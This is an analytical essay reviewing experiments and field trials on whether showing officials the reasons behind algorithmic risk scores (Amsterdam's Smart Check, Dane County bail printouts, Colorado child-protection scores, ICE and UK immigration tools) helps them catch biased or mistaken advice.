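*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested both claims on 600 people recruited online. Participants read 14 short biographies, each with an AI's recommendation, and decided whether the person described was a professor or a teacher. The AI made six errors, all in line with gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

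One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". A third saw the recommendations with highlighted words associated with gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife". The highlights came from two different models, but the researchers had picked biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so all three groups received equally biased advice.

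People who saw the gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 among people who saw the job-related words. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that they also overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often. But they were no better at identifying wrong advice, and they rejected significantly more correct advice than people who saw no highlights. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, differences that could easily be due to chance.

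Highlighting gendered words changed which professors participants mistook for teachers. Without highlights, they mistook 41.3% of the women but only 21.9% of the men. Gendered highlights cut that gap from about 19 points to 9.7, because participants mistook fewer women and more men. This spread the errors more evenly but did not reduce them overall.

Highlighting job-related words widened the gap, as critics of listed reasons would predict. People who saw these highlights were less likely to correct the AI when it called a male teacher a professor (p = .011). However, they also wrongly reclassified more women teachers as professors, against the stereotype. The highlighted words may have made everyone sound more academic, as well as making the AI look fair.

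Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared direct gender bias with bias through a proxy. They asked 350 people to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The researchers had trained the models to favour men, and chose applicants so that the AI predicted on-time repayment for three of every five men and two of every five women. Some participants saw profiles that gave the applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model marked down women's colleges. Some participants in each group also saw a chart of how much each factor had counted for or against the applicant.

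When gender was on the chart, people more readily recognised that the model was unfair, but they still approved fewer women than people without a chart did. When the model disadvantaged women through the university they attended, the chart also reduced approvals of women, and it made people no more aware of the unfairness. One participant wrote about an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." Another suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not tell from the charts whether the AI was discriminating.

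The charts also raised participants' measured accuracy. But the researchers had invented the applicants' genders and linked them to repayment, so participants could score better partly by sharing the model's bias.

The researchers then warned participants that the AI had failed a common test of discrimination, which requires women's approval rate to be at least 80% of men's. They also told some participants which universities were associated with women. Among people who saw universities and charts, these warnings led to more approvals of women. But people who had both the charts and the warnings did not make measurably fairer decisions than people who had neither, so the warnings seem mainly to have undone the harm from the charts.

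These two experiments got different results when people could see that the AI used gender. One likely reason is that Schoeffer's gendered model used only gendered words, so anyone who dismissed them had no reason left to follow it. On the loan charts, gender was one of six factors, so someone could set it aside and still agree with the AI, as one participant did, citing "the large amount of negatives aside from gender". A list of risk factors in a benefit office would look more like the loan chart.

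### What people do after the biased advice stops

An official may carry a system's bias into decisions she makes without it. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked people to act as hiring managers and choose one candidate from each of a series of pairs. Participants judged 20 pairs alone, then 20 with an AI's recommendation, then 20 alone again. Each profile had a photograph and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. In each round, 14 pairs had a man and a woman. In those pairs, the AI always recommended the man to half of the participants and always recommended the woman to the rest.

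Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to different advice. For example, the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher. These explanations never mentioned gender, and they were false, because the AI would have recommended the same candidate whatever the education score. Only eight of the 294 people in the main analysis noticed any systematic bias.

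People followed the AI about 70% of the time, and the explanations did not significantly change that. But in the last round, people who had seen no explanations moved towards the AI's bias, so those who had worked with the male-biased system chose men more often than at the start. People who had seen explanations moved the other way, choosing women more often after the male-biased system and men more often after the female-biased one (p = .003 for the difference between the two patterns).

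Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people resist the AI's preferences, perhaps because they sensed a bias that they could not name. This result is odd, since the explanations concealed the bias, and it needs to be replicated. To rule out real differences in merit, the researchers counted only pairs with equal total scores, which left 130 people in four groups of 31 to 37. Even if the effect is real, it is a poor safeguard, because people swapped one bias for its opposite. They also did so only after they had stopped receiving the advice, whereas an official who sees a packet with every case never stops receiving it.

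### Professionals who knew the system could discriminate

The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals would do better. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to return. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

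About a third of the professionals decided without AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

Everyone who had an AI also saw its reasons. The screen gave each of six characteristics a grade in pluses and minuses, next to an overall grade for the applicant. In the researchers' example, "male" has two pluses and "female" has two minuses, which would show an official very plainly that gender had counted. The researchers had also told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

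The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, but those with the generic AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce bias over nationality.

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not obeying it blindly. They also had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, because it predicted performance better than the fair one (about 91% accuracy against 85%, on the data the researchers used to build both). In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests above their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted.

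No group received an AI's advice without reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the grades reduced discrimination or increased it. It does show that listing gender openly, together with a warning, did not make professionals more sceptical of the biased system than of the fair one.

In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices, but no more with either AI than without one. This only partly supports the study's conclusion that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Such behaviour would resemble that of Dutch police officers, who trusted advice that matched their judgement.

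### Bias in how people use a score

A list of the model's factors cannot reveal bias that enters afterwards, when a person decides how much weight to give the score. Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* tested for such bias in 2019, with experiments on whether to release defendants before trial. Participants who saw a risk score applied it unevenly depending on the defendant's race. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk on the work, reports that people who saw the scores showed additional bias and became more averse to risk.

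The participants were not judges, and working judges may use such scores differently. But the finding means that an agency could remove all bias from its model, list the reasons accurately, and still treat two groups differently. A judge who accepts a high score for one defendant and dismisses the same score for another can give a sensible reason each time.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a welfare model that was both fair and understandable. Caseworkers there decide which welfare applications need a closer look, and investigators can then demand bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take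 over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the kind of readable model that Räz tested on Swiss jobseekers. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It removed some of these variables after a council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected to the use of data such as year of birth. In March 2022, the council still asked the city to abandon the project.

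*Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's public entry for Smart Check, describes how staff were to handle a flagged application. The tool would show which data had led to the flag, and an enforcement officer would check whether the application merited investigation. A second officer would investigate, and a third employee would decide. The city also planned training and written instructions to counter automation bias.

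The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then tested it for bias in 2022. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives these results for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
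| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. If the true rate of problems differs between groups, correcting one of these gaps generally widens another. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

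To do this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more weight to those whose cases had not, and it did the opposite for Western applicants. It also tested its own caseworkers for bias, which is unusual. The next table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

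| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the model | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men, much as before |
| Corrected model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports found that the correction made the model more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents compared with people without children, an effect the city did not look for.

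The city then ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot between spring and late summer 2023. Its biases were now the reverse of the original model's and matched those of the caseworkers. The journalists found that Smart Check flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding applications that should be flagged. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, however, reports that the final evaluation found fewer false alarms and an apparent improvement on the old method, but could not establish whether the model discriminated.

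Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called "a bit like no decision". The city's own tests had found that the caseworkers' screening was biased against women and Dutch nationals.

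### What readability did for auditors and for caseworkers

The city found Smart Check's bias against non-Dutch applicants by counting wrongly flagged people in each group, which it could also have done for a model that nobody could read. Nobody found the bias by reading the model, because nationality was not in it. Smart Check therefore doesn't prove that readable models expose bias, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Its readability did help journalists, who could build an imaginary applicant and see how each fact would change the score. The benefit recipients who objected to the use of year of birth needed only a list of the inputs.

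The city's openness mattered more than the type of model. The city gave the journalists several versions of Smart Check. Privacy law prevented it from sharing data about individuals, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own records. Outsiders would have learned much less from an agency that used a readable model but refused such requests.

There is much less evidence on how the reasons affected staff. None of these accounts compares officers who saw the reasons with officers who did not, so the pilot can't show whether the reasons led anyone to reject a mistaken flag. At best, the reasons could have helped officers catch errors in one person's file. An officer who read that an applicant had several addresses could check whether this was true and decide whether it mattered, but could not have learned from it that the model was wrongly flagging more women than men.

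### One case or many

An official can sometimes see discrimination in a single case. If the listed reasons for refusing someone include gender or nationality, she can object without any statistics. But if the agency leaves the characteristic out, as Amsterdam did, she won't see it among the reasons, and the model may still treat groups unequally. When the experiments showed gender openly, people usually recognised it or had received a warning about it, but many still followed the advice.

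Bias through a proxy, unequal error rates and uneven use of a score can be detected only by comparing many cases. Amsterdam's original model wrongly flagged 13.7% of Dutch applicants and 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, an auditor would need about 1,300 people in each group and would have to know whether each of them should have been flagged. The pilot covered fewer than 1,600 applications in total, so the city's inconclusive evaluation is unsurprising, and some of the apparent reversal may have been due to chance.

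A caseworker who spent twenty minutes on each application would need nearly 870 hours to see that many, and she would rarely learn which flags were wrong. The task is even harder for smaller groups, because there are fewer people to count. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that a model corrected for bias against migrants in general could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes.

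The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Commission's experiment, recommends continuously monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. An official could then see a pattern across her decisions that isn't visible in any single case. To produce this data, an agency has to know each applicant's sex and nationality. Amsterdam kept both out of Smart Check's 15 factors, but needed them to test whether the model was fair.

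## What happens in working courts and agencies

Officials have other cases waiting, a supervisor and people who may blame them for a mistake. Most participants in the experiments described so far had none of these, and any of them could change the effect of a list of reasons. An official with forty cases to finish may read only the recommendation. One who fears blame may check every line, or may follow the advice because it gives her a defence if the decision turns out badly.

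The fullest evidence comes from two randomised trials on real cases, one in a Wisconsin court and one in a Colorado child protection agency. Both compared officials who had a tool with officials who had none, but did not test the same tool with and without reasons, so any effect could come from the score, the reasons or the tool as a whole.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides whether someone who has just been arrested can leave jail before trial by signing a promise to return to court or must deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age, current charge and criminal record to produce scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local formula turns these into a recommendation. Local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the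 recommendations together, so the same scores can lead to different advice elsewhere, according to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to another kind of explanation for the PSA.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the commissioner a printout if the case number was even and nothing if it was odd. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age information behind them, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). It was close to a short list of reasons, but it gave the supporting facts without picking out the few that had counted most.

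In the court sessions that Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) watched for *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, the commissioner could hardly overlook the printed advice but had very little time to check it. He dealt with 20 to 40 people per session, typically in three to seven minutes each, and looked at the printout while rereading the charges and the police affidavit. He often asked the lawyers to explain why they wanted something different from what it recommended, although they had received the printout only minutes before. If nobody mentioned it, a member of staff usually did.

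*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared his decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 cases from the first year. Staff worked out the recommendation in every case, whether or not he saw it. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release without payment, and he agreed | 85.1% (510 of 599) | 88.6% (543 of 613) |
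| Tool recommended cash bail, and he agreed | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |

Overall, he agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often when he could see its advice. He released 705 people without payment in each group, so the printout changed which people had to pay but hardly changed the number.

It is harder to tell whether he chose better. If he released someone who then missed court, the records show it. If he demanded bail from someone who would have come to court anyway, nobody can observe the mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues get round this by using the random assignment. The number of people wrongly asked for bail equals everyone who would have come back after a free release, minus those who had a free release and did come back. The first number is unknown, but on average it is the same share of both groups, so it cancels out when one group's error rate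 is subtracted from the other's:

change in error rate = change in share released who missed court − change in share released who attended

In the first-year data, 23.1% of the group without printouts were released without payment and missed court, compared with 23.3% of the group with printouts. Another 51.6% and 51.1%, respectively, were released without payment and attended. The error rate was therefore about 0.8 points higher with the printout, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no improvement in accuracy. In their analysis, following the tool's recommendations every time would have produced worse decisions than the commissioner's, mainly because the tool recommended bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. The commissioner had moved slightly towards those recommendations, but not enough to do measurable harm.

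The full trial had similar results. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45% were released without paying when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when he did not. But 28% of people in the printout group later faced a new charge, compared with 27% in the other group. The researchers also found no significant differences in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

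Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The scores were poor at separating risky people from others in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to make little difference. They estimate that having to pay it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even a perfect score with a perfect explanation could barely have changed the crime figures, and the trial is weak evidence of whether the commissioner understood what he was reading.

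### What the commissioner thought he was doing

Jason Hanson, the commissioner who conducted most of the hearings, told Greiner and colleagues that he began with the missed-court score and the facts behind it, especially any missed dates in the past two years. He found the tool useful partly because its inputs were mostly the ones he would have considered himself. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which seemed crude to him because its definition of violence covered laws with words such as "shove" but not, as he understood it, firing a gun into a building. Nicholas McNamara, a judge who sometimes reviewed bail later, also read the scores along with the records behind them. He set the violence flag aside too, because he did not know how it was calculated.

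These accounts give modest support for showing officials the facts behind a score, because both men said they used the parts of the printout they could trace to a person's record and discounted a part they could not. However, two people's accounts of their own habits are weak evidence, and the data fit Hanson's account badly. In first-year cases with the flag, 42.6% of people were released without payment with the printout, compared with 57.2% without it. The flag may not have caused this drop, since people with the flag may well have had high scores on the other scales too. Still, an agency that relied on interviews to find out what its officials use could easily be wrong.

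Hanson also believed the printout improved his decisions. When a researcher asked, he said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on crime, court attendance or time in jail.

He also said that, as he got used to the tool, he could partly guess its output in cases without a printout. If he acted on those guesses, the two groups became more alike and the trial understated the tool's effect. The county stopped randomizing cases four years before the final results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, told court officials that staff would provide printouts in all eligible cases from 3 January 2020.

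### A score without reasons in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a child protection tool in a large Colorado county, but not the one where researchers recorded caseworkers' meetings. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. When a household first came up, a computer randomly made its risk score available to the team or hid it, and the same setting applied to any later reports about that household.

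The tool gave the same kind of score as Douglas County's, from 1 to 20. The score summarised the family's history with the agency and did not reflect the new allegation. Workers knew what kinds of data the tool used, but the screen did not show why a score was high or low. Teams recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Child-protection workers investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score, so the tool had almost no effect by the usual measures of reliance. Yet children whose scores were available to workers went on to have fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. A combined index of these visits fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and hospital visits for injuries fell by 21% (p = 0.068).

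The teams seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. A computer had assigned families at random, so the two groups should have been in equal danger at the start. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, those in the score group came to less harm afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries in a larger share of the children they visited, an increase of about five percentage points from 6%.

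These results are promising but tentative. The main finding is only just statistically significant. The most striking one, a 60% fall in the number of children in the worst 1% of the index, was not part of the original plan. Low-scoring Black children had been far more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children. Teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates, but the whole sample included only 170 Black children. Gaps in harm between groups also appeared to narrow, but this could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result for those gaps, but Grimon and Mills dropped it after finding a software error.

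The teams' notes offer a clue to how the score could help even if nobody followed it. When the score was available, the notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, with a similar increase for words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on what had changed. But the researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded people to think about family history.

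If they are right, a bare score directed officials' attention to something worth checking, which is what defenders expect listed reasons to do. A list might have done this better, or it might have kept the team on the past events the model counted and away from the new allegation. Grimon and Mills leave the effect of different presentations to later research.

| | Dane County | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
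| What officials saw | Scores, a recommendation and the facts behind them | A score and a probability, without reasons |
| Who decided | Usually one commissioner, in minutes | A team that had to agree |
| Decisions moved towards the tool | Yes, modestly | No |
| Later outcomes | No measurable change | Fewer hospital visits linked to harm |

The table shows that officials can follow a tool more without getting better results, and that their results can improve even when they don't follow it more. It does not show that reasons are useless and bare scores work, because the two trials differ in almost everything else, including how well the tools predicted and how much the officials' decisions could affect what happened next.

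### The effort of saying no

Neither trial tested a rule that many agencies adopt, under which an official has to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The effect of such a rule is easy to work out in principle. Suppose the caseworker in the rent case regards a wrong payment and a wrong refusal as equally bad, each with a cost of h. Rejecting the recommendation also costs her c, the trouble of writing an explanation and perhaps defending it to a supervisor. If she thinks the advice is wrong with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of p × h, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × h + c. She should reject it when:

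p > ½ + c ÷ 2h

An official who doesn't have to explain rejecting the software's advice rejects it whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If she must write an explanation, and writing it feels a fifth as bad to her as making a mistake, she needs to be 60% sure the advice is wrong before she rejects it. If she is only 55% sure that the software is wrong about an applicant, she follows its advice and he loses his money. The rule makes her accept more good advice and more bad advice, without helping her tell them apart. It has less effect when she takes mistakes more seriously, because writing the explanation then feels less bad by comparison.

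Even if officials had to write a sentence to justify accepting a recommendation as well as rejecting it, accepting would be easier when the screen lists reasons for the recommendation. They could copy those reasons to justify accepting it, but would have to compose their own to justify rejecting it. Adding reasons could therefore raise acceptance even if no official found them persuasive. Testing this would require an experiment that varied the reasons and the paperwork separately.

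There are reasonable arguments for asking officials to explain their decisions only when they reject a risk score. A supervisor needs to know why staff depart from the usual course, and an official who has to write down her reasons may notice that she has none. But mistakenly accepting a score can do as much damage, and the supervisor then has no written explanation to review.

The British Home Office's tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), has this unequal rule. Privacy International adds that officials can change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one. The department's account appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over a freedom-of-information request. IPIC uses fixed rules, not machine learning, to suggest which case staff should work on next. The Home Office encourages staff to reject unsuitable suggestions. An accepted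 suggestion has no effect until staff also enter the action in the main casework system, which offsets some of the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting.

The two sides also disagree about what the tool is for. The Home Office denies that the tool recommends whether to grant an application or bail, or that staff use it to decide on removal directions. Privacy International points to training materials that mention recommendations about the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and returns. The regulator accepted the Home Office's description, but it was ruling on whether the department could withhold documents and did not examine how carefully officials review the tool's suggestions.

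Privacy International raised that issue with the same regulator on 18 August 2025 in its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which covers IPIC and a second tool for reviewing electronic monitoring. It argues that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that human review may sometimes be so thin that the software in effect decides alone. In a statement published by Privacy International, representatives of people affected said that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban on unlawful use of the tools. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's case page recorded no outcome.

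The most useful figures would be how often officials accept IPIC's recommendations and how often they are right to do so, but neither account gives them. The Home Office says it checks a random sample of data from its rules each year, which may reveal a faulty rule but would not reveal an official who accepts every recommendation.

### Officers who objected anyway

Override records exist for a similar tool in the United States, and they show that requiring officials to explain their disagreement in writing does not necessarily make them defer to the tool. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced a risk assessment in 2012 to help decide whether to detain or release immigrants. Officers and supervisors who disagreed with it had to type in an explanation. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. The table shows how often officers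 disagreed with the tool's security classifications in two versions of the software.

| | Classified as low risk | Classified as high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.3, around the 2012 election and the following year | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| Version 6.3, May 2015 to October 2016 | 20.3% | 1.7% |

Officers rejected nearly a third of the low-risk classifications in the earlier version, even though doing so required typing. They objected far more often when the tool was lenient than when it was severe, as we would expect if officials follow their own judgement. This is a reason for caution about the formula above, because having to spend a few minutes does little to deter people who feel strongly that the advice is wrong.

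Officers' objections also varied with events unrelated to the case. While version 6.3 stayed the same, their overall dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 presidential election approached. On Monday 26 September, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump, who had made immigration restriction central to his campaign. Officers rejected about 26% of low-risk classifications in the surrounding weeks, but 43.5% on the Tuesday and 53.1% on the Wednesday after the endorsement. In a statistical model in the same paper, average dissent for those weeks is much lower, at 7.4%, so the exact levels are doubtful, but dissent still rises after the endorsement.

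A list of the tool's reasons would probably not have prevented this, since the facts of the cases can hardly have changed so much in two days. The list might still have given officers more to dispute.

Officers dissented from the tool much less in 2015 than in 2012, partly because ICE had responded to their objections by bringing the tool closer to their views. In January 2014, headquarters announced that the software would give more weight to criminal records, so that fewer people would count as low risk. One stated aim was to reduce how often supervisors needed to override it. By February 2015, further changes had ruled out release for several groups, many of whom, according to Koulish and Calvo, were plainly no security risk. An agency that looked only at the totals could have wrongly attributed the whole drop in dissent to officers' growing trust in the tool.

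The records contain officers' objections but not what happened to the people concerned, so we can't tell whether an officer caught a dangerous error or wanted to detain more people. There was also no comparison group of officers who could disagree without typing an explanation, so the effect of requiring one is unknown.

### Time pressure and fear of blame

Koulish and Calvo expected officials in busy offices to dissent less, because reading a file and writing a dissent takes time. They measured this by the gap between dissent from low-risk and from high-risk classifications, after allowing for differences in the cases. A larger caseload went with a smaller gap in version 2.3, as they predicted, but with a larger gap in version 6.3. Overwork may lead some officials to accept the classification and others to rely on their instincts, and these data can't show which is more common.

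The Colorado trial is more recent, and its results are more hopeful. Almost all of the benefit came from difficult cases. Access to the score reduced the harm index by about 0.10 standard deviations in reports where the team's notes showed uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, and made no difference in the rest. The pattern was the same for discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes and for children with a recent hospital visit. Grimon and Mills think a simple tool helps most when it takes over tedious work that would otherwise use up an official's attention.

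That fits the cost-benefit account of checking, in which people verify advice when the effort is small compared with what is at stake. It also suggests that a list pointing to three documents is of little use to an official who has no time to open them. The Colorado teams could spend a quarter of an hour on a hard case, while the commissioner in Dane County had at most half that.

High stakes don't necessarily make people more accurate, either. If an immigration officer releases someone who then commits a crime, the newspapers may report it, but few people will ever know if the officer detains someone harmless. ICE officers disagreed with the tool's low security ratings more than with its low ratings for the risk of absconding, and Koulish and Calvo attribute this to the greater social and professional risk of releasing a future criminal. In the formula above, an official in this position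 no longer counts both mistakes equally. She may see the reasons for a severe recommendation as protection from blame, and worry that accepting the reasons for a lenient one will expose her to it.

Agencies can influence this balance by deciding which mistakes they look for. A benefit office that audits only overpayments gives its caseworkers a motive to accept every recommendation to withhold money, and improving the reasons shown beside the score would not remove that motive.

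### Telling officials to ignore the result

Canada's immigration department takes the opposite approach to its visa triage, in which software sorts applications before officers decide them. It tells officers not to let the result influence them, rather than asking them to justify departing from it.

An instruction to disregard the software's result is weaker than keeping the result off the screen. An officer who has seen that the software classed an application as complex may look for problems in it, even if she sincerely tries to ignore the label. If she sees no label, she may still guess the result from the queue the application arrived in. The instruction alone does not show whether she sees a label or knows the sorting rules. Mixing in control cases, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does with benefit advances, would make such guesses less reliable.

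A hypothetical example shows why it helps if officers judge independently of the software. Suppose 100 applicants all deserve visas, and the software wrongly marks 20 of them as doubtful. An officer working alone wrongly refuses one in ten, whether or not the software marked them as doubtful, so she refuses two of the 20 and eight of the other 80. She and the software disagree on those eight, so the department could ask a second officer to review them. It would miss only the two mistakes that she and the software both made.

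Now suppose she sees the marks, and they lead her to refuse half of the 20. She makes ten mistakes in that group instead of two, and in all ten she appears to confirm the software, so comparing her decisions with its marks would no longer reveal them. The advantage of not seeing the marks is smaller if she and the software tend to miss the same things.

Hiding the result can keep officials from finding and correcting errors. In the rent case, the caseworker found another man's claim in the applicant's record because it was on her list of reasons. A visa officer who doesn't know why the software marked an application can't report that the software relied on someone else's travel history. She might decide that application correctly but leave the false record in place for the next one. She also can't correct a mistake in the sorting itself, such as a long delay for an applicant whose case was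 simple.

The effect of showing officers the software's result and the reasons for it depends on the kind of error. Seeing both could help them catch a wrong fact in one file. But if the software flags too many people from one country, seeing the flags could lead officers to make the same error. A department that hides the result from officers therefore needs someone else to check the software's inputs and error rates.

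### What an agency would have to record

An agency that already shows reasons could find out whether they help, but rarely from its ordinary case records alone. The trials and override records suggest what to add.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The score, advice and reasons exactly as displayed, with the software version | ICE's dissent rates fell partly because the tool changed |
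| The official's view before she sees the advice | Otherwise agreement may be mistaken for reliance |
| Which documents she opened, in what order and for how long | Reasons may prompt checking or replace it |
| Her grounds for accepting as well as rejecting | Mistaken acceptances otherwise leave no trace |
| Who decided, with what experience, caseload and time | Reasons may help in a quiet week and not in a busy one |
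| What happened afterwards, including appeals and corrected errors | Agreement cannot show who was right |

The last row is the hardest. The Colorado researchers used hospital records, which the agency did not control. They found no detectable change in how often people reported the same children again, so an agency that looked only at its own files might have concluded that the tool had failed. A benefit office could ask experienced staff to reopen a random sample of accepted and rejected cases without seeing the score or the first decision. That would also reveal some of the mistakes that never lead to an appeal.

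Even with complete records, the agency could not measure the effect of reasons if every official saw them in every case. It would have to leave them out of some cases at random while showing the same score and recommendation, a comparison neither trial made. It would also have to decide what to randomise. If one caseworker sees reasons on Monday's cases and not on Tuesday's, she may carry over what she has learned, as Hanson thought he did. Assigning whole teams avoids this, but differences between the teams could then be mistaken for an effect of the reasons. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate several judges with different biases, and examines how those biases would alter a trial's estimate of a tool's effect.

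A large office could collect enough cases to measure this. Suppose reasons raise the acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 75%, as in the earlier example of an office with 1,000 cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the office would need about 150 wrong recommendations with reasons and 150 without. If one recommendation in five is wrong, that means reviewing about 750 cases in each group. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take more than 7,000 cases in each group.

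## Whether another format works better

An office that ran such a trial could test other formats at the same time. Researchers have proposed several, usually in response to a complaint about the short list, such as that people don't read it or that it gives only one side of the case.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people accept advice without thinking about it, a better explanation may not help, because they may not think about that either. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and chose a replacement that would taste similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions with reasons, but picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the photographs.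 Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

| Picking out the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, across all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people who used them still did far worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. The designs hardly changed overall accuracy. Judging by the averages, people who used them were right on about 67% of the photographs where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately, so they seem to have followed less of the good advice as well as less of the bad. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement,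 over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

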